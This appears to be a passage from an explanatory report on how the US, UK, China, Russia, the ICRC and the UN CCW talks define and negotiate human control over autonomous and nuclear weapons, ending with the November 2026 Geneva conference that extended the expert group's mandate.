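The United States prefers the term "judgment" because "control" can suggest that somebody must be able to steer or stop the weapon at every moment. The British policy published in 2022 calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. "Involvement" is the loosest of the three terms, because a person can be involved without controlling anything. The policy's wider principles apply to other defence AI, including decision-support software. The UK has also said it does not intend to develop fully autonomous weapons.

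Earlier drafts in the UN talks combined several of these ideas in the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Bonnie Docherty, delivering Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement to the talks on 1 September, urged states to link "human" to both "judgment" and "control". Otherwise, a government might argue that a person had exercised the judgment and that software could provide the control.

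### The UN text on lethal autonomous weapons

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that already restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A group of government experts has discussed lethal autonomous weapons for 12 years and has spent the last three drafting elements of a new instrument. The draft prohibits some weapons and sets rules for the rest.

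Paragraph 36 of the text before the group in September listed practical measures to implement the general phrase. They included oversight by a responsible chain of command, so that a person could assess whether an attack was lawful and consider its ethics, and limits on the type of target and the time, area, scale and number of attacks. Only a human would be able to change the system's targets and mission settings, and people would have to be able to deactivate or neutralise the weapon.

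These measures apply at different intervention points. Commanders would set the limits during planning, engineers would have to prevent the software from changing them, and operators would need a way to switch the weapon off after release. The text concerns weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, so it would not cover software that proposes targets to an officer.

The rule on mission settings may be the easiest to build into a weapon, because it doesn't require a fast operator or a live link. A drone that had lost contact could still finish an approved attack, but its software could not enlarge the search area or add vans to the list of targets. The rule would probably also prohibit weapons that behave like the uncrewed vehicle in the fictional evacuation, which exceeded its commander's limit when its message did not get through.

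#### Must control be constant?

A requirement for human control throughout an operation is hard to meet in air defence, where a crew may have only seconds to decide and no way to recall an interceptor. If it meant that a person must be able to intervene at every moment, it would forbid weapons that protect crews and towns from missiles.

Under one interpretation, control need not be constant as long as a commander sets limits beforehand and can still shut down the whole battery. "Deactivate" would then refer to the system, not to each missile it has fired.

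But the same reading could excuse a munition that searches a town for 20 minutes with no communications link, because its commander also set an area and a time. A workable rule would therefore have to depend on the surroundings and the kind of target, as well as on whether the commander set limits. The term "context-appropriate" allows for these distinctions but does not specify them.

#### Where states and the ICRC stand

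Russia argues that existing law already governs these weapons and has long held that states should choose their own forms and methods of human control. That would let each force use methods that suit its equipment and decide alone whether they were good enough. In a 2024 working paper, it argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns with states' defence interests. The United States also opposes moving straight to a treaty and favours voluntary norms, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

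China has supported a ban in principle but has described the forbidden weapons narrowly. In a 2022 working paper, it listed the features of "unacceptable" systems, including a complete absence of human control during the task, no way to stop the weapon once it has started, and the ability to expand its own functions through learning. A weapon that could be switched off would seem to fall outside that description, even if it chose its own human targets.

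A group of seven states, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, wants a legally binding protocol. They argue that the laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions. Opponents can reply that the duty to verify a target applies whatever technology a force uses. Both claims can be true, since a general duty may still leave a commander unsure how long a weapon can search without a person checking.

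The ICRC also wants a binding treaty that preserves meaningful human control. Since 2021 it has called for limits on the use of autonomous weapons, and for bans on those whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict and those that target people. The ban on weapons that target people would go well beyond the September text. Human Rights Watch also wanted that ban, but advised states to adopt the draft first and negotiate the ban later.

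### Nuclear weapons

Governments have found it easier to agree on human control of nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should maintain control over the decision to use them. Their statement was political, and it neither defined control nor provided a way to check compliance. The UK has similarly committed to keeping its nuclear weapons under human political control.

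The Senate committee's draft would give the American commitment legal force by prohibiting the use of AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed banning AI from nuclear targeting in a separate bill, but the committee's draft would not do so. It would therefore leave open how much software may influence a president's decision. Software could still rank the possible targets, and a president with only minutes to decide would have little chance to examine the ranking.

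### Which decisions each rule covers

The table compares the rules by intervention point. "Covers" means that the rule applies to a decision-support system or to the people using it.

| Rule | Main intervention points | Covers decision-support systems? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law of armed conflict | Planning, target approval, release, and flight while someone can still act | Yes, through the duties of the people who use them | Binding |
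| Directive 3000.09 | Design and testing, with a general duty of care at release | No | US policy |
| Pentagon AI strategy and presidential order | Adoption of AI at all stages | Yes | In force, but they set no minimum for human review |
| Senate committee's draft | Design and testing, release, flight, assessment | Probably, at least in part | Not yet law |
| Anthropic's contract limits | The permitted uses of a model, before any operation | Not when people approve the targets, unless the use is mass domestic surveillance | Rejected by the Pentagon |
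| UN draft, paragraph 36 | Planning, design, release, flight | No | Not binding |
| British policy | Design, planning and use of AI | Yes, under its general principles | National policy |
| US–China statement | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Not expressly | Political commitment |

Only the law of armed conflict places firm duties on the person who approves a target proposed by software, and under that law armies decide how many targets the person reviews in an hour. Most of the newer rules are mainly about the weapon, so an army could comply with a strict rule on autonomous munitions while giving its analysts 36 seconds to review each building on a list.

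### The November 2026 conference

The CCW's member states met in Geneva in November to decide what would follow the experts' work. A group of seven countries had proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer, who was due to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower timetable on 23 October, with 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028. Six days later, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject.

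A vote of that size could not settle the matter in Geneva, because the CCW works by consensus and any of its 128 parties can block a decision. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The United States, Russia and other military powers blocked a mandate for a treaty.

On 21 November the conference instead gave the expert group two more years to "elaborate an international instrument". According to JURIST, states will decide only after the drafting is finished whether the instrument will be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the decision a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules, and Stop Killer Robots criticised the delay to a ban on weapons that target people.

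The compromise keeps the United States and Russia in the talks. A treaty without them would not bind two of the forces most likely to use these weapons. But the compromise also lets either country block a binding text in 2028, and both can keep developing and deploying such weapons during the two years until then. States that want a treaty sooner could negotiate one elsewhere, as supporters of the bans on landmines and cluster munitions did, but it would bind only the countries that joined.
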